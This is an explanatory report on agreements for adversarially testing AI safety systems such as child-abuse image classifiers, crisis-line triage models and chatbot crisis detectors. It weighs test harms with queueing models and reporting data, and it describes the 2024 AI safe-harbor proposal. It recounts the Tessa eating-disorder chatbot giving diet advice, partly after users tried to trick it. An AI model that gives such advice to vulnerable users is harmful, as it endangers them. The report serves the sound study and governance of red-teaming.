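# Scope and disclosure agreements for adversarial testing of AI systems that protect vulnerable people

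## The systems under test and the people who depend on them

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Security engineers have tested software this way for decades, and AI developers now do the same with their models. It is harder to do safely when the system protects people at risk. Such systems include software that searches uploads for images of child abuse, models that choose which message a crisis line counsellor reads first, and chatbot features that detect suicidal users.

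These systems make mistakes that can lead to a death or put an innocent person under investigation, so someone has to look for them. But a careless test can also harm people, for example by keeping a counsellor busy while a real caller waits. A tester who gathers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to test a detector may also be committing a crime, since most countries forbid anyone to make or possess it. The evaluator (the outside person or body that does the testing) therefore usually has to agree terms with the operator (the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its users).

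### How platforms find abuse images

Hash matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified as illegal. When a user uploads a file, software computes a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and compares that with a database of hashes of known material. If they match, the platform can block or remove the file automatically. SCL, a British society for technology law, points out that no reviewer has to look at it. The technique works for any kind of catalogued image. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends it for explicit pictures shared without the subject's consent.

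A new image has no entry in the database, so a platform needs a child-safety classifier to find it. This is a model that estimates whether content or conduct is sexual abuse or grooming of a child. The model gives each upload a score, usually between zero and one. If the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the upload typically goes to a human moderator, who views the file and judges whether it is illegal. If it is, the platform removes it and reports it to a clearinghouse, which passes such reports to police. In the United States, the clearinghouse is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Grooming detection can follow the same sequence, with a conversation in place of the image.

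Each step has greater consequences than the last. Scoring a file costs a fraction of a cent. A moderator's review takes time and exposes the moderator to the material, and a report can start a police investigation of a named person.

British rules are about to make such classifiers much more common. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK regulator for communications and online safety, announced measures against CSAM. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that Ofcom recommends automated detection of previously unidentified abuse images and wider hash matching for known ones. The recommendation on unidentified images covers certain platforms, including all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. The same report cites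 an analysis of police data by the NSPCC, a children's charity, which found an average of 100 child abuse image crimes a day in the UK.

None of this is in force yet. Either House of Parliament can object during a 40-day period. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects this in early 2027.

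Sources differ on how binding the measures are. The title of Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) makes them sound compulsory, while Murray calls them recommendations. Both descriptions have a basis in the Online Safety Act 2023, which places duties on providers. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) explains that the codes describe measures providers can take to comply with those duties. Providers can choose other measures, but they must still meet the duties.

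More platforms will soon be running classifiers on material where no database can confirm whether the result is right. The package also recommends that platforms ban users who share CSAM, so an innocent person can lose their account if a moderator misses a false alarm. SCL reports that Ofcom is considering going further by directing certain services to use specific technologies, with a consultation next year. If many platforms use the same tool, a flaw in it will affect all of them, and it will matter much more who hears about it first.

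### How a crisis line ranks its messages

Crisis lines that work by text or chat often receive more messages than their counsellors can answer. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) cite these figures in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* as a reason for building their own system. Many services answer in order of arrival, which can leave someone in immediate danger behind a dozen people who could safely wait.

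A triage tool changes the order in which counsellors answer the people who write in. A model scores each person's opening messages for urgency, the software places the conversation in the queue by score, and the next free counsellor takes the one at the top. The tool doesn't add counsellors, so moving one person up moves others down, and every false alarm near the top of the queue makes someone else wait longer.

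The best-known example is Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteer counsellors answer by text message. The organisation's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes its early history. When the service started in 2013, staff listed 50 words they thought a person at high risk would use, and any conversation that opened with one of them went to the top of the queue. This worked reasonably well, but a texter who wrote that they were depressed and *not* suicidal was flagged, while some people in immediate danger used none of the 50 words. The organisation then replaced the list with a model trained on conversations that counsellors had afterwards marked as high-risk. On a sample of more than 45,000 new conversations, false alarms fell by 52%, but misses fell by only 13%.

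By December 2017, Crisis Text Line was using a newer model built from several neural networks. Its post *Detecting Crisis* reports that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk of suicide in their first conversations, which means it missed about one in seven. The post gives no rate of false alarms, so the 86% is hard to judge, because any system can find more people in danger by flagging more people. The post also says that the service was "positioned to" reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues report that, with machine learning, the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3.

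All of these numbers predate 2025, when the service received more texts from people in the United States than in any earlier year, according to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*. They don't show how accurately its queue works under that load. The organisation has also taken on a role in judging other people's systems. In August 2026 Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it would help the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, write safety standards for AI products that young people use. The first standards are due in late 2026 or early 2027.

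A telehealth provider in New Zealand uses AI at the same point in the queue for a more modest purpose. Whakarongorau Aotearoa runs 1737, a national number that people can call or text to reach a counsellor. *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service* (McBeth, 2026) reported that the provider handles more than 7,000 interactions a day across its services. In April 2026 it announced an AI tool named Welcome. Microsoft's *Whakarongorau Aotearoa New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI Welcome service* said the tool would start in May, first for text messages to 1737 and for the webchat of Women's Refuge. RNZ, the public broadcaster, called it a screening tool, but its report doesn't suggest that the tool ranks anyone. Welcome asks people why they are getting in touch, passes their answers to the counsellor and offers empathetic replies while they wait. People learn straight away that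 they are talking to an AI and can choose to wait without chatting to it. An evaluator of Welcome would look for different failures from those of a ranking model, such as a hurtful reply to someone in distress or a wrong account of their situation passed to the counsellor.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Two numbers usually describe a detector. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as real. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

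Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1) is a useful example because Swaminathan and colleagues published both its design and its errors. They built it for Cerebral, an American online mental health company. Cerebral's patients had a chat system for matters like appointments and prescriptions, but many also used it to ask for help in a crisis. CMD-1 looks for messages that suggest suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. A filter first drops every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then uses the wording of each remaining message to estimate the probability that it is a crisis. Every ten minutes, a script posted the messages that scored above a set threshold to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists read them and marked each alert as appropriate or not. Other staff continued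 to refer any crises they came across to the specialists.

The team set the threshold by weighing missed crises against false alarms. Six people, among them clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, said how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one real crisis, and after discussion the group settled on 20. If a message has probability *p* of being a crisis, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20 × *p*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a well-calibrated model should flag everything above that. The threshold in use was lower, at 0.01. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argues that the clinical teams who use a model should make this choice, not the people who build it. An evaluator may therefore mistake a tradeoff the operator chose, such as accepting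 a great many false alarms, for a flaw.

The main trial ran through October 2022 and covered 102,471 messages from patients, of which about one in 200 was a real crisis. The paper reports a sensitivity of 97.5%, meaning that the system missed one crisis in 40, and a specificity of 97.0%. The specificity seems to apply only to the 9,795 messages that got past the word filter. Wrongly flagging 3% of the harmless messages in that group would produce about 280 false alarms, which is consistent with the paper's finding that 66% of alerts were real. If the system had wrongly flagged 3% of *all* the harmless messages, the specialists would have had some 3,000 false alarms and roughly 540 real crises, so only about 15% of alerts would have been real. When a detector looks for something rare, a small change in specificity greatly changes the share of alerts that are real.

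The sensitivity figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers assumed that CMD-1 was right to ignore a message unless a specialist later recorded it as a missed crisis, so a crisis that no staff member noticed would count as a correct decision. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the real crises among the messages that the word filter dropped. One table lists 28, while the analysis of failures mentions four. If 28 is correct, the system as a whole caught closer to 93% of crises than 97%, which would still be a good result but would mean more than twice as many missed patients.

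An earlier trial shows how much results depend on the choice of test messages. On 481 messages from 2021 and 2022, with the same threshold, the model had 99% sensitivity but only 12% specificity, so it flagged nearly nine in ten of the harmless messages. The researchers attributed this to having collected what patients wrote in the week before a recorded crisis, which they did to get enough examples of crises. Harmless messages from such a week are often bleak and hard to distinguish from crisis messages. An evaluator who writes difficult test messages should expect similarly low specificity, and the score will be a poor guide to how the system performs on ordinary messages.

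CMD-1 also shortened response times. Stanford HAI reports a fall from over 10 hours to about 10 minutes, while the paper gives an average of more than 9 hours before CMD-1 and a daily median of between 8 and 13 minutes with it. The paper's two figures are not strictly comparable, since a few messages left unread over a weekend can raise an average a lot, but that is unlikely to account for much of a gap this size. Nearly all of the remaining delay came before the alert appeared in Slack, where the specialists typically dealt with it within a minute. They could do that because the load was light, at about 800 alerts in the month, or 26 a day, and a few dozen invented crises a day would have doubled it.

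Operators of child-safety classifiers face a different trade-off between false alarms and misses. If a platform received ten million images a day, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would still flag about 10,000 lawful images daily. Moderators would have to review all of them, and each mistake could lead to a ban or a police report. An operator in that position may well choose a higher threshold and accept more misses, which no crisis team would do.

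### Chatbots that detect a crisis

People in crisis also turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle these conversations, links this to the shortage of mental health professionals: nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

Crisis detection in a chatbot starts with a word list or a classifier that checks what the user writes. When it finds signs of suicidal thinking, the chatbot changes its reply and shows a hotline number. Some designs also alert a trusted contact, so a relative or friend whose details the chatbot already has receives an alarming message about someone they love.

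*From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes CARES-MDD, a chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong that uses a simple version of the first two steps. It screens for words linked to suicide, self-harm and hopelessness. When it finds one, it suspends its normal replies and displays a fixed page of 24-hour hotlines. The research team reviews its content and responses every week. This specialised tool relies on keywords, so it probably shares the weaknesses that Crisis Text Line found in its own list of 50 words.

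The hotline a chatbot refers people to is often a service like 1737 or Crisis Text Line. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reported that this Irish messaging service was seeing more young people referred by chatbots, and that they arrived in greater distress. They take longer to calm down, and when counsellors cannot calm them, they call the emergency services. A chatbot can therefore send people to a crisis line run by a separate organisation, even if the two organisations have no agreement with each other. A tester who meant to test only the chatbot, but follows its referral to see whether it works, ends up in the crisis line's real queue.

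### Who has a stake in a test

The operator has the most decisions to make, but it often did not build the system. The vendor is the company that supplied the model or tool. Cerebral ran CMD-1 and employed some of the people who built it, so it was both operator and vendor. Whakarongorau operates Welcome, which runs on Microsoft's Azure AI, so Microsoft is a vendor. When someone finds a flaw, the operator can switch a feature off or put more people on the queue, but it may be unable to repair a model it doesn't own.

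The evaluator may be a university group, a security firm, a public body or a single researcher, and some test without being invited. The New Zealand company Groov runs a wellbeing chatbot that directs users to the 1737 helpline when they need more support. According to FutureFive's *Groov AI health coach lifts user confidence by 32%* (2026), Groov said that one unsolicited test had found gaps, that these had since been closed, and that no user data had been exposed.

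Only the operator, vendor and evaluator can sign an agreement, but the testing it permits also affects counsellors, the clearinghouse, the police and users. Counsellors answer whatever reaches the top of the queue, real or not. The clearinghouse and the police have to treat the reports they receive as genuine until they learn otherwise. The users include suicidal people, abused children and people wrongly accused because of a classifier error, and most of them never learn that a test took place.

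These agreements come from software security, where companies have long let outsiders attack their products under agreed rules. A scope agreement sets out in writing what an evaluator may test, how, how much and when. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, report or ban an evaluator who follows stated rules. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately, then publishing it after allowing time for repair.

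Security testers can often work on a copy of the system with invented customers, which an engineer can restart if it crashes. There is no copy of the counsellors who staff a crisis line, so a fake emergency that reaches them takes up time they can't get back. The helpline of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, tripled its staff and still lost as many as a quarter of its calls, according to Swaminathan and colleagues, and *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes crisis counsellors as in short supply and at risk of burnout. The test material can also be illegal. A security tester can usually write a malicious file and keep it on a laptop without breaking any law, but in most countries an evaluator who created and kept the kind of images that a child-safety classifier looks for would be committing a serious crime.

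## What goes wrong when a test is not coordinated

An evaluator who tests a live system without telling the operator can do harm. Real callers may wait longer, and moderators, clearinghouses and police may spend time on an invented case. Test messages can distort the operator's statistics or the data it uses to retrain a model. The operator may mistake the test for an attack and restrict a feature that people rely on, and the evaluator may lose an account or come under investigation.

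Only a little of the evidence for these harms comes from actual tests. Most comes from hostile campaigns, innocent mistakes and ordinary overload, which strain the same staff and systems as a careless test would.

### Longer waits for real callers

A counsellor who opens a test message can't know that nobody is in danger, and may still have to assess the risk even if they strongly suspect a test. Ellin (2024) reported in *Crisis hotlines are being targeted for sexually harassing phone calls* that counsellors at centres answering 988, the US suicide and crisis number, must check every caller for risk of suicide, including callers who are abusive or playing a prank. The centres also can't block numbers, because an abusive caller may have a real crisis later. A convincing test can therefore occupy a counsellor for as long as a real conversation, while other people wait.

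How much longer they wait depends on how busy the line already is. Call centre planners often estimate this with a model called M/M/c. Take a line with ten counsellors whose conversations last half an hour on average. Each can finish two an hour, so together they can take 20, and 18 real contacts arrive an hour. Write $c$ for the number of counsellors (10), $\mu$ for the conversations each can finish in an hour (2) and $\lambda$ for the arrivals per hour (18). Then $a = \lambda/\mu$ is the average number of busy counsellors (9), and $\rho = a/c$ is the share of their time in use (0.9). The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new contact finds every counsellor busy:

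$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

The mean wait is that probability divided by the spare capacity:

$$W = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

With 18 contacts an hour, $C$ is 0.67 and the spare capacity is two conversations an hour, so the mean wait is about 20 minutes. If an evaluator adds one test conversation an hour, $C$ rises to 0.83, the spare capacity falls to one, and the mean wait rises to about 50 minutes. The test is one contact in 19, but it uses half of the spare capacity. A second test each hour would use the rest, and the queue would grow without limit.

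The result depends heavily on load. If the same ten counsellors had 12 real contacts an hour instead of 18, one test an hour would raise the mean wait from 46 seconds to 79 seconds.

The 50 minutes is also a long-run average. A queue this full takes days of constant load to reach that average, so an evaluator who sends one message and then stops won't cause everyone's wait to more than double. But in the same model, one extra half-hour conversation on the busy line adds a little over four hours to later callers' combined wait.

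The model assumes that contacts arrive at random, that conversation lengths vary randomly around their mean, that each counsellor handles one conversation at a time, that nobody gives up waiting and that nobody has priority. The last two assumptions matter most here.

Real callers sometimes give up waiting. A variant called Erlang A accounts for this by giving each caller a random amount of patience, and *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) uses it for emergency calls. If callers to the busy line would wait half an hour on average before hanging up, the mean time in the queue is under three minutes, and one test an hour adds only about half a minute. However, about 1.5 real callers an hour give up without the test and 1.9 with it, so roughly every three hours of testing, one more person hangs up without speaking to anyone. Even this may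 be too optimistic. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, finds that Erlang A understates the staff needed because it assumes that people who hang up never call back, when on a real line some of them do.

Priorities matter because a triage tool may put a test near the top. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a textbook, derives the waits for a single server who finishes each job before taking the next most urgent one. The result extends to ten counsellors if urgent and ordinary conversations last equally long on average. With $W_0 = C/(c\mu)$, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the shares of capacity that urgent and ordinary contacts take up, the mean waits are

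$$W_1 = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_1}, \qquad W_2 = \frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_1-\rho_2)}$$

Suppose that four of the 18 real contacts each hour are urgent. One test an hour then has these effects, depending on where the triage tool ranks it:

| Rank of the test | Mean wait, urgent callers | Mean wait, ordinary callers |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Below all real contacts | 3.1 minutes | 31 minutes |
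| Ordinary | 3.1 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Urgent | 3.3 minutes | 66 minutes |

A test that looks urgent does the most harm because it goes ahead of every ordinary caller already in the queue. It also competes with the callers in most danger, who otherwise wait barely longer when the service is busy. A test that looks ordinary joins the back of the queue and delays only the people who arrive after it, but repeated tests of this kind do nearly as much damage in the long run as urgent-looking ones. A test that the tool ranked below every real contact would do much less harm, but it would wait more than eight hours on average for an answer.

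Real lines usually have more spare capacity than this one. *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports that monthly average waits on 988 in the 2025 fiscal year were about 30 seconds for calls, one to nine minutes for texts and one to five minutes for chats. If a local centre doesn't answer within a set time, generally two minutes for calls and five for texts and chats, the contact goes to a national backup centre. A test at a busy local centre may therefore send a real caller to a counsellor who knows less about local services, without making them wait very long.

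Crisis lines don't always have spare capacity, though. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) cites a survey in which 71% of 988 centre leaders said they were short of staff. In an earlier review of the same line, GAO reported that federal officials attributed longer waits for texts and chats in June and July 2024 to a surge in volume. Officials also said that long conversations delay the next answer, as happens in the model.

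The closest documented case of invented crises delaying real callers is a 2022 attack in which users of the online forum 4chan flooded the Trevor Project, a crisis service for young LGBTQ people, with fake pleas for help. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that people who needed help had waited longer as a result, and the service put a banner on its website warning of delays. The organisers wanted to block the queue, and an evaluator would normally send far fewer messages. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2016) reports 119 completed calls, 15 chats and 14 texts during two months of covert testing in 2015. The line was then receiving about 534,000 calls a year, so test calls made up roughly one in 760 calls during that period and probably delayed veterans very little. The same number of calls to a small local centre in one evening could cause much longer delays.

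### False cases for moderators, clearinghouses and police

Suppose an evaluator poses as an adult grooming a child to test whether a platform notices. If the classifier works, a moderator reads the conversation, believes it is real and reports it. The company has little discretion, because US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking that they discover. According to NCMEC's *The CyberTipline* (2026), analysts then judge whether a child may be in imminent danger and where the offence might be happening, and make the information available to the appropriate police force. A more convincing test therefore takes up the time of more people, from moderators to analysts and police.

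The CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Staff escalated more than 53,000 to police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about one report in 400, or 145 a day. A test that imitates a child in danger is aimed at this urgent group. One false report makes no difference to the total, but in this group it takes attention from the children who need it soonest.

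Many genuine reports are hard to use as well. In more than 10% of companies' 2025 reports, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had happened, so it could not refer them to a particular local force. More than half of the reports from Amazon AI Services had this gap. The company made more than 1.1 million reports about possible CSAM in AI training data, and none contained information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Amazon was screening data, not testing anyone's safeguards, and had a reason to report what it found, but this routine work produced about one in 20 of NCMEC's reports that year.

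The effect of such reports on police work is less certain. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups. Officers said they spent time on reports they should have set aside and overlooked others that might have revealed ongoing abuse. To show why, the paper describes a detective's morning with eight new reports. The detective spends 30 minutes on a video before realising that it duplicates an earlier case, and 15 minutes closing three reports about the same well-known meme. The detective also gets a search warrant for a file that nobody at the platform had opened, and finds the same meme again. These times are illustrative and do not come from timing real officers.

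False alarms about adults add to the work. Grossman says in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) that police are exasperated by reports of people who are clearly adults. Platforms still report borderline images because they can be fined for not reporting CSAM they know about. A moderator who suspects a test but isn't sure is under the same pressure and will probably report the test material too.

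A test report could waste more police time than a typical bad report. Police can quickly put aside a report with no location or user details. A report from a well-designed test may have both, along with content that nobody has seen before, so it looks like a case worth pursuing. Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that two reports can look almost identical to an officer even though only one would lead to a child who is being abused. The claim that test reports could waste more time is an inference from the well-documented general problem of wasted police time.

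### Test data in the operator's records

Test contacts end up in the operator's data alongside the real ones. In the Veterans Crisis Line test, a contractor recorded the time, length and routing of every call, including the test calls. GAO could pick out the test calls because its staff had kept their own records. An operator that doesn't know about a test has no such records, so it counts the evaluator's conversations as real.

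That hardly matters with 119 calls among tens of thousands, but it matters more when the event being counted is rare. CMD-1, the crisis detector at Cerebral, handled roughly 540 real crises in the month of its main trial and appeared to catch 97.5% of them. If an evaluator had sent 50 invented crises that the model missed, and staff had logged them as real, the measured sensitivity would have fallen to about 89%. Fifty that the model caught would have raised it slightly. In either case, the clinical team could have changed its threshold in response to invented crises.

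If a test message is used to retrain a model, its effects could outlast the test. Stanford HAI describes how CMD-1's developers started with a random sample of 200,000 messages from Cerebral's chat system. They labelled the messages based on factors including crisis words and whether the patient had reported a crisis in the past week. A test message in such a sample could be mislabelled either way. If staff believed it and labelled it a crisis, the model would learn the evaluator's idea of how a suicidal person writes. If they recognised the test and labelled the message harmless, the model might learn to miss a real crisis message with similar wording, which is worse. This harm is plausible, but so far it is inferred from how training works, not drawn from a recorded case.

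### A test that looks like an attack

An operator that sees a burst of strange messages has to guess who is sending them. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, faced this problem in 2023 with Tessa, a wellness chatbot on its website. Sharon Maxwell, a weight and body image consultant, tried Tessa and wrote on Instagram that it had given her potentially harmful advice, including about restrictive dieting. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the post helped start an online controversy, and on 30 May NEDA announced it was disabling Tessa indefinitely.

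In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed at least part of the trouble on "bad actors" who had been trying to trick the chatbot. She said that traffic had jumped by 600% the week before, and that off-message replies had made up only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. That figure probably includes the surge. If so, it mixes ordinary use with curiosity and deliberate provocation, and is a poor measure of how often Tessa failed the people it was meant for. Thompson told HuffPost that even 0.1% was too high a rate for harmful messages.

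Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, the company that supplied Tessa, told HuffPost that he was grateful to those who had "tested the service out of concern" and that others had behaved differently. Cass was still trying to work out how a supposedly closed system could have produced diet advice, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. That would have been easier if evaluators had told Cass in advance which messages were tests.

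The Tessa case is good evidence that an operator can fail to distinguish testers from attackers, but weak evidence that this hurts users. A chatbot that gives diet tips to people with eating disorders should probably be taken offline, whoever exposed the problem. Users did have fewer places to get help because NEDA was also closing its human helpline, but NEDA had made that decision earlier.

The more worrying possibility is that an operator keeps the system running but makes it stricter. It might block messages from new accounts or filter out wording that the tests had in common, and so block real users who resemble the tester. Crisis centres already restrict some callers. At Path Crisis Center in Illinois, Ellin reported, people who make repeated abusive calls can go on a list for 24 hours, and counsellors may transfer them to a voicemail message, but only after checking for risk of suicide.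 An automatic filter set up hurriedly during a suspected attack might have no such check, though there is no documented case of a test leading an operator to install such a filter.

### Evaluators who lose accounts or face an investigation

The best-documented harm to someone doing this kind of work happened to Mark Russo, an independent developer. He was building an app that detects nude images on the user's own device, so that the pictures stay private. To measure its accuracy, he used NudeNet, a public collection of more than 700,000 images that other researchers had cited and used. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that after Russo unzipped the collection into his Google Drive, Google's automated moderation found child abuse images in it.

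On 31 July 2025 Russo lost access to everything connected to his Google account, including 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps and earned money from them. He appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google upheld the suspension and later rejected a second appeal.

Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline. The charity compared the images with known material and reviewed matches by hand. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful to minors. More than 120 showed victims who had been identified or were already known. The dataset may contain more harmful images, because the charity did not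 look for abuse images that were new to it.

The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. More than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images themselves. It sent the site a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there.

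Russo got his account back only after a journalist from 404 Media asked Google about it. A spokesperson said that Google had detected CSAM but that "the review should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

The case shows that someone doing legitimate work on one child-safety system can trigger another, and that an honest explanation may not be enough to undo the result. A company that treats everyone who triggers an alarm alike also risks losing useful reports such as Russo's, which led to the removal of material that had been online for six years.

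Russo's case does not show that Google punishes people who test its safeguards. He never set out to test Google, had no reason to ask its permission and did not know what he was uploading. A safe harbor for people who test Google's products might not have covered him. The detector was right about the images, but the human review and the appeals failed. 404 Media knew of no other developer banned for using the dataset, so the case is weak evidence of how common such bans are.

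The published account also doesn't mention a police investigation of Russo. PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* describes a case in which police did investigate. A father photographed his son's groin for a doctor, and Google identified the pictures as CSAM and reported them to NCMEC. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. He wasn't testing anything either. An evaluator who deliberately uploaded suspicious material would set off the same process and find it harder to claim innocence.

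### Tests that reach no responder

Much of this doesn't apply to the most common kind of outside test, in which a researcher types invented crisis messages into a general chatbot. The researcher usually gets an automatic reply and perhaps a hotline number. No counsellor reads the messages, so no caller waits longer. Researchers doing this work shouldn't have to take the same precautions as those testing a crisis line's queue, and the extra paperwork could discourage useful research.

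The exemption ends when a person has to act on the test. This can happen if the evaluator follows the chatbot's referral to a hotline, or if the chatbot alerts a trusted contact. It happens by design when the chatbot is the first point of contact for a staffed service, as Welcome is for New Zealand's 1737 line.

Tests about child abuse can also reach people, even on a general chatbot. Character Technologies and X.AI, which both run chatbots, each made at least 100 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025. More than half of each company's reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, though NCMEC says that X.AI's reports have since improved. Excluding Amazon's reports on training data, more than 182,000 reports that year involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate abuse images with AI. An evaluator who asks a chatbot for such an image to see whether it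 refuses appears to be trying to generate one, so the company may report the account even if the chatbot refuses.

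## Permission to test and the protection it gives

Hacking laws depend on permission. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, can face criminal charges and lawsuits from companies. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. An operator that agrees to a test therefore protects the evaluator by authorising the access and by giving up some or all of its own right to sue, report or ban them. The strength of this protection depends on the form of the permission and on who else has a say.

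### From silence to a signed agreement

If an operator publishes nothing about testing, an evaluator who types invented messages into its public chatbot is in much the same position as any other user, because the service is open to everyone. But the evaluator has no promise to rely on if the operator objects later, and the risk grows as a test moves away from ordinary use. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, had police at his door when his research was mistakenly suspected of a link to WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

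Terms of service that forbid testing are worse for the evaluator than terms that don't mention it. Their only benefit to the evaluator is a warning, and they give the operator a clear ground for closing the account or suing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such terms at the leading AI companies. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

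A published disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what they may do to find one. It gives the evaluator an address to write to and some evidence that the operator wants reports, but it may not include a promise not to sue. OpenAI requires people who send it an encrypted incident report to share the information unconditionally, so an evaluator who wants conditions, such as a publication date, has to raise them some other way. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and not to disclose it without notice from the company. Anthropic adds that it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing.

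Most such policies deal with security. They may not cover an evaluator who discovers that a triage tool ranks messages containing teenagers' slang too low, because that flaw involves no break-in or data leak.

With a standing safe harbor, the operator makes its promise to anyone who follows the rules, so evaluators don't have to ask first. The code-hosting company GitHub promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its site policies and won't give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission.

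A standing safe harbor is usually weakest in its conditions, which the company wrote for its own products. IBM requires researchers to stop once they confirm a vulnerability or come across sensitive data, and it decides how much time it needs for a repair. It also excludes any test that impairs access to a system. This exclusion is reasonable for a web server, but if a crisis line copied it, the safe harbor might not cover any realistic test of the live queue, because every such test takes up a counsellor's time.

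A signed agreement is the strongest form of permission. The two sides can name the system, the dates and the people involved, and settle doubtful cases before anyone sends a message. The evaluator also has a document to show if a platform or a police officer asks questions. In return, the operator usually gains influence over who tests and what they look at. OpenAI, for example, vets and selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides which projects to offer them. The agreement protects evaluators only if they keep to it, and it binds only the parties who signed.

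### The 2024 proposal for AI

Safe harbors were already common in software security when Longpre and colleagues proposed them for AI in March 2024. The group had reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no legal promise. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let people appeal enforcement decisions.

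The paper proposes two separate commitments. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and waives any terms of service that forbid it. In a technical safe harbor, the company promises not to penalise the researcher's account. Researchers need both, because an automatic filter can close an account even if the company's lawyers have no objection to the research.

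The technical promise is harder to keep, since an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their name, institution, topics and timetable. When the company's filters flag an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check that the institution is recognised, that the violations fit the registered topics and dates, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses the account can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who answers within a fixed time such as 30 days.

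Registration would suit a university team that tests how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. It would be less help to someone like Mark Russo, the developer whose account Google suspended, because he worked alone and didn't know he had anything to register. Registration also doesn't cancel a US platform's legal duty to report apparent CSAM.

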